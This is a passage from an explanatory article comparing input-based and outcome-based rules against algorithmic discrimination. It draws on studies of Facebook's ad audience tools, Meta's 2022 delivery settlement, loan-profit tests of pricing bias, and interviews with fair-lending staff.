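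*Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability Under the Civil Rights Acts* raises a legal objection to policies focused on outputs, which it says may facilitate illegitimate discrimination or involve fairness corrections that courts are unlikely to accept. It proposes an "Input Accountability Test", a statistical test of each input based on US employment law. The concern about corrections is reasonable, because a lender that has to equalise results may start treating applicants differently by race. The concern applies less to measuring a gap, because the lender can respond by improving its data or choosing another model.

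These are good reasons to keep reviewing inputs that someone can recognise or deliberately chose, but they hardly apply to 200 website visits that an algorithm combined by itself.

### Capping proxy power

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) considers three rules: banning proxies altogether, choosing the model with the least total "proxy power" among those that perform equally well, and capping proxy power. A cap would extend input review to combinations of inputs.

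To illustrate the comparison, Fagan describes a bank whose model predicts default from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint accounts they hold. Both predict default only because they are associated with divorce. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, their predictive power falls to zero. The statistician then finds that a history of military service, which in this example is unrelated to marital status, predicts default just as well. The bank should switch to military service, because it can then remove the proxies without losing accuracy. Fagan admits that such a replacement is unlikely if marital status really explains default.

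The comparison no longer settles the matter when the replacement is slightly less accurate. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could develop caps over time, as courts and developers learn how much proxy power different variables have. Fagan thinks small losses of accuracy probably reflect differences in measurement technique, so a simple cap would be cheaper than arguing about each loss. Fagan would leave claimants responsible for finding better models, provided they can get data to test them.

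The comparative rule would do nothing about the 200-input model, because all its accuracy comes from predicting the group, and any reduction in proxy power would also make it less accurate. A regulator could instead cap proxy power, measured by how well the inputs jointly predict the group. With a cap at an AUC of 0.85, the lender could keep 50 of the inputs, which have an AUC of 0.84, and the gap would fall from 6.7 points to 3.4.

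In FinRegLab's test, the models with 652 inputs had higher adverse impact ratios than the models with 44, meaning they approved relatively more minority applicants. Extra inputs can only add information about race, so a cap on how well the inputs predict race might have pushed lenders toward the simpler models. The cap would also be hard to enforce evenly, because a lender could report a low AUC by using a weak method to predict race.

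A regulator could instead cap how well the final score predicts group membership. The AUC would be 0.98 for the score that adds a point for every yes and 0.5 for the score with no gap. But such a cap is an outcome test, and it would raise the same question of how much of a gap real differences in risk can justify.

### Facebook deletes the obvious inputs

Facebook removed inputs from a large model used in its advertising tools. Its Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people and found other users with "common qualities". The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook in 2018 over discrimination in housing adverts. In a settlement in March 2019, Facebook agreed that for housing, credit and employment adverts, the tool would ignore age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, ZIP code and whom users were "interested in". Facebook called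 the new version Special Ad Audiences.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two versions by uploading lists of voters whose characteristics they knew. They ran the same advert to each resulting audience and recorded who saw it. When the list contained only women, the people who saw the advert were 96.1% women with the old tool and 91.2% with the new one. When it contained only men, they were over 99% men with the old tool and over 95% with the new one. The results for age were also very similar.

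Facebook didn't report race, so the researchers measured it indirectly. They created audiences from lists of 10,000 Black or white voters in North Carolina, then told Facebook to exclude a separate list of up to 900,000 Black or white voters. They used the drop in Facebook's estimate of the audience's size to calculate how many of the excluded voters had been in it.

| Starting list | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
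|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61% | 16% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62% | 12% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 17% | 42% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10% | 36% |

In these figures, the new tool was no less skewed by race than the old one. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 lists for each race, the skew persisted but was slightly smaller. They knew the race of only a small part of each audience, so the evidence is weaker for race than for gender.

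They also imagined an employer that wanted applicants similar to its own staff. They created a Special Ad audience from Facebook employees' email addresses and showed it a general advert for job searches. Men made up 88% of the people who saw the advert, compared with 54% for an audience based on random Americans. An employer might easily have assumed that the tool's restrictions made such an audience safe to use.

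Sapiezynski and colleagues don't accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. The new tool compared people's online behaviour, which reveals many of the characteristics that Facebook had deleted, as the 2013 study of Likes found. The restrictions also didn't cover the separate system that decides which members of an audience see an advert. When the researchers aimed adverts for different jobs at the same random audience, 72% of the people who saw those for supermarket work were women, and 66% of the people who saw those for work in artificial intelligence were men.

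In August 2019, the US housing department proposed a rule that relied on the same idea. It would have let a company defeat a disparate-impact claim by showing that its model predicted a valid objective and that its inputs did not rely materially on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected classes. A lender using the 200-input model could have presented each input as innocuous. The department dropped the sections on algorithms from its final rule in 2020.

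### A settlement about who sees the adverts

In 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, reached a settlement with the US Justice Department that set targets for results. Meta had to build a system that makes the people who see a housing advert resemble the people eligible to see it. For each advert, the system compares each group's share of recent impressions of all adverts among eligible users with its share of impressions of that advert. An impression is one showing of an advert to one person. The difference, which the settlement calls variance, is

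$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_g\left|\text{eligible share}_g-\text{delivered share}_g\right|$$

If the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women but delivery is 40% men and 60% women, the variance is 10%. Meta had to keep variance at or below 10% for gender in 91.7% of adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, and for race in 81% of them. The system estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. When delivery drifts from the target, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users, which doesn't require anyone to work out which inputs caused the drift.

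Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical adverts for products such as golf, hair care and college courses, labelling one in each pair as a housing advert to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

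That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares. They estimated them from the average delivery of the adverts the system had adjusted, so those adverts were bound to look fairly close to the target. A direct comparison provides better evidence. The hair care advert's audience was normally 60–65% Black, but it was 43–44% Black when the advert was labelled as a housing advert.

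Meta had voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit adverts, without published targets. When the same advert was labelled as employment or credit, its audience was 55–60% Black, much closer to the result without the system. This comparison used only one advert and three audiences, but it suggests that the binding targets mattered.

The targets also count impressions instead of people, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. They give every advert the same weight, whatever its audience size, so Meta could meet the race target while leaving the largest 19% of adverts unadjusted. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% had 79% of all impressions. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta exploits this, but the outside reviewer, Guidehouse, would have trouble detecting it, because it checks Meta's calculations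 using data that Meta supplies and runs no test adverts.

Finally, a smaller gap does not necessarily help anyone. Meta's system reduced the number of people each advert reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair care advert, both groups saw it less. Imana and colleagues tried an alternative based on splitting the advertiser's budget. It reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so these losses were avoidable.

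The two Facebook studies examined different parts of the advertising system, so they aren't a controlled comparison of input rules and outcome rules. Still, deleting eight profile fields barely changed who saw adverts, while setting a delivery target changed it substantially without anyone identifying a proxy.

### Testing profit on 79,251 loans

Equal delivery is a plausible goal for housing adverts, but equal approval rates or interest rates are harder to defend as a goal for lending, because groups may differ in how often they repay. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared profits on loans to different groups. It used 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online lending platform made in 2019. The data included every repayment and all the risk variables in the platform's model. The platform had estimated borrowers' race and gender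 from information such as their names.

The test comes from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices each loan accurately for its risk, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Higher returns from one group suggest that the lender overcharges it. Comparing default rates is less reliable. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10%. If most approved members of one group have a risk near 3% and most in another have a risk near 8%, their default rates will differ even though the lender applied the same standard. Controlling for all the model's inputs is no better, because a model that doesn't use group membership charges people with the same inputs the same price, whatever their group.

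Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men had received favourable prices, and women had paid too much.

Coots and colleagues found that differences in risk did not explain the pattern. The platform demanded higher returns on riskier loans, and Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, so it should have earned more from them. The pattern also did not change when the researchers simulated every approved applicant accepting the first offer, so it did not seem to come from some groups shopping around more.

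The most likely cause was miscalibration, meaning that predicted default rates didn't match actual ones. The platform didn't share its risk score, so the researchers trained their own blind model on the same variables. Their model underestimated defaults by Black borrowers and slightly overestimated defaults by women. The platform's interest rates showed the same pattern. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

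Adding race and gender to the model corrected its predictions but raised its AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that leaving out race and gender made almost no difference. Using the corrected model would have reduced approvals by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raised them by 1.5 points for women. It would also have been illegal disparate treatment.

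The test covers only pricing, so a lender could reject minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans accurately and still pass. Imperfect estimates of race may have made the differences look smaller than they were. The results come from one lender, though Coots and colleagues cite similar errors in other credit scores.

A profit test also can't detect a diffuse proxy. In the 200-input example, members of group A are 10 points riskier, but the blind model predicts a gap of only 6.7. It underestimates A's risk by about 1.7 points and overestimates B's by the same amount, so loans to A would earn less and the lender would appear to favour A. With 1,000 inputs, the model would identify the group more accurately and the error would shrink to about 0.5 points. A perfect proxy would produce equal profits and pass the test. Profit tests can therefore identify groups that pay more than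 their risk warrants, but not whether a lender estimates risk by inferring race.

### How fair-lending staff judge models

Lenders already mix these approaches. Staff who spoke to Black and colleagues described sorting inputs into coloured lists, then testing the outcomes of the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans. They judge the results in widely different ways. One institution compares predicted default rates for each group with historical ones, and rates a model as low risk if it doesn't widen the gap between groups. The 200-input model would pass, because it predicts a smaller gap than the real one.

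A lawyer at another institution said the institution often ran no statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, partly because staff weren't sure what they would change. Gillis criticises this confidence in familiar inputs.

Many lenders also keep the people who build models away from data on race, and some don't let them see the test results. One engineer described modellers who learned only that they had to change a model, not how to change it. They might guess how if the model had one strong proxy, but they would have little chance if the proxy were spread across many inputs. Another lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias without showing anyone's race, but limits how often they can use it, because someone who ran 150 versions of a model through it could start to recover the demographic information.

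Executives usually decide whether to adopt a fairer model, and they can overrule the fair-lending team. Several interviewees said that examinations by regulators influenced their work more than the threat of lawsuits did. A lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". One engineer said that firms tested mainly for race and sex, and had little interest in other protected characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

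None of the interviewees came from smaller lenders or state regulators, and some may have described their employers' practices too favorably. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from its credit rule, so they describe what lenders did when they expected federal examiners to check for it.
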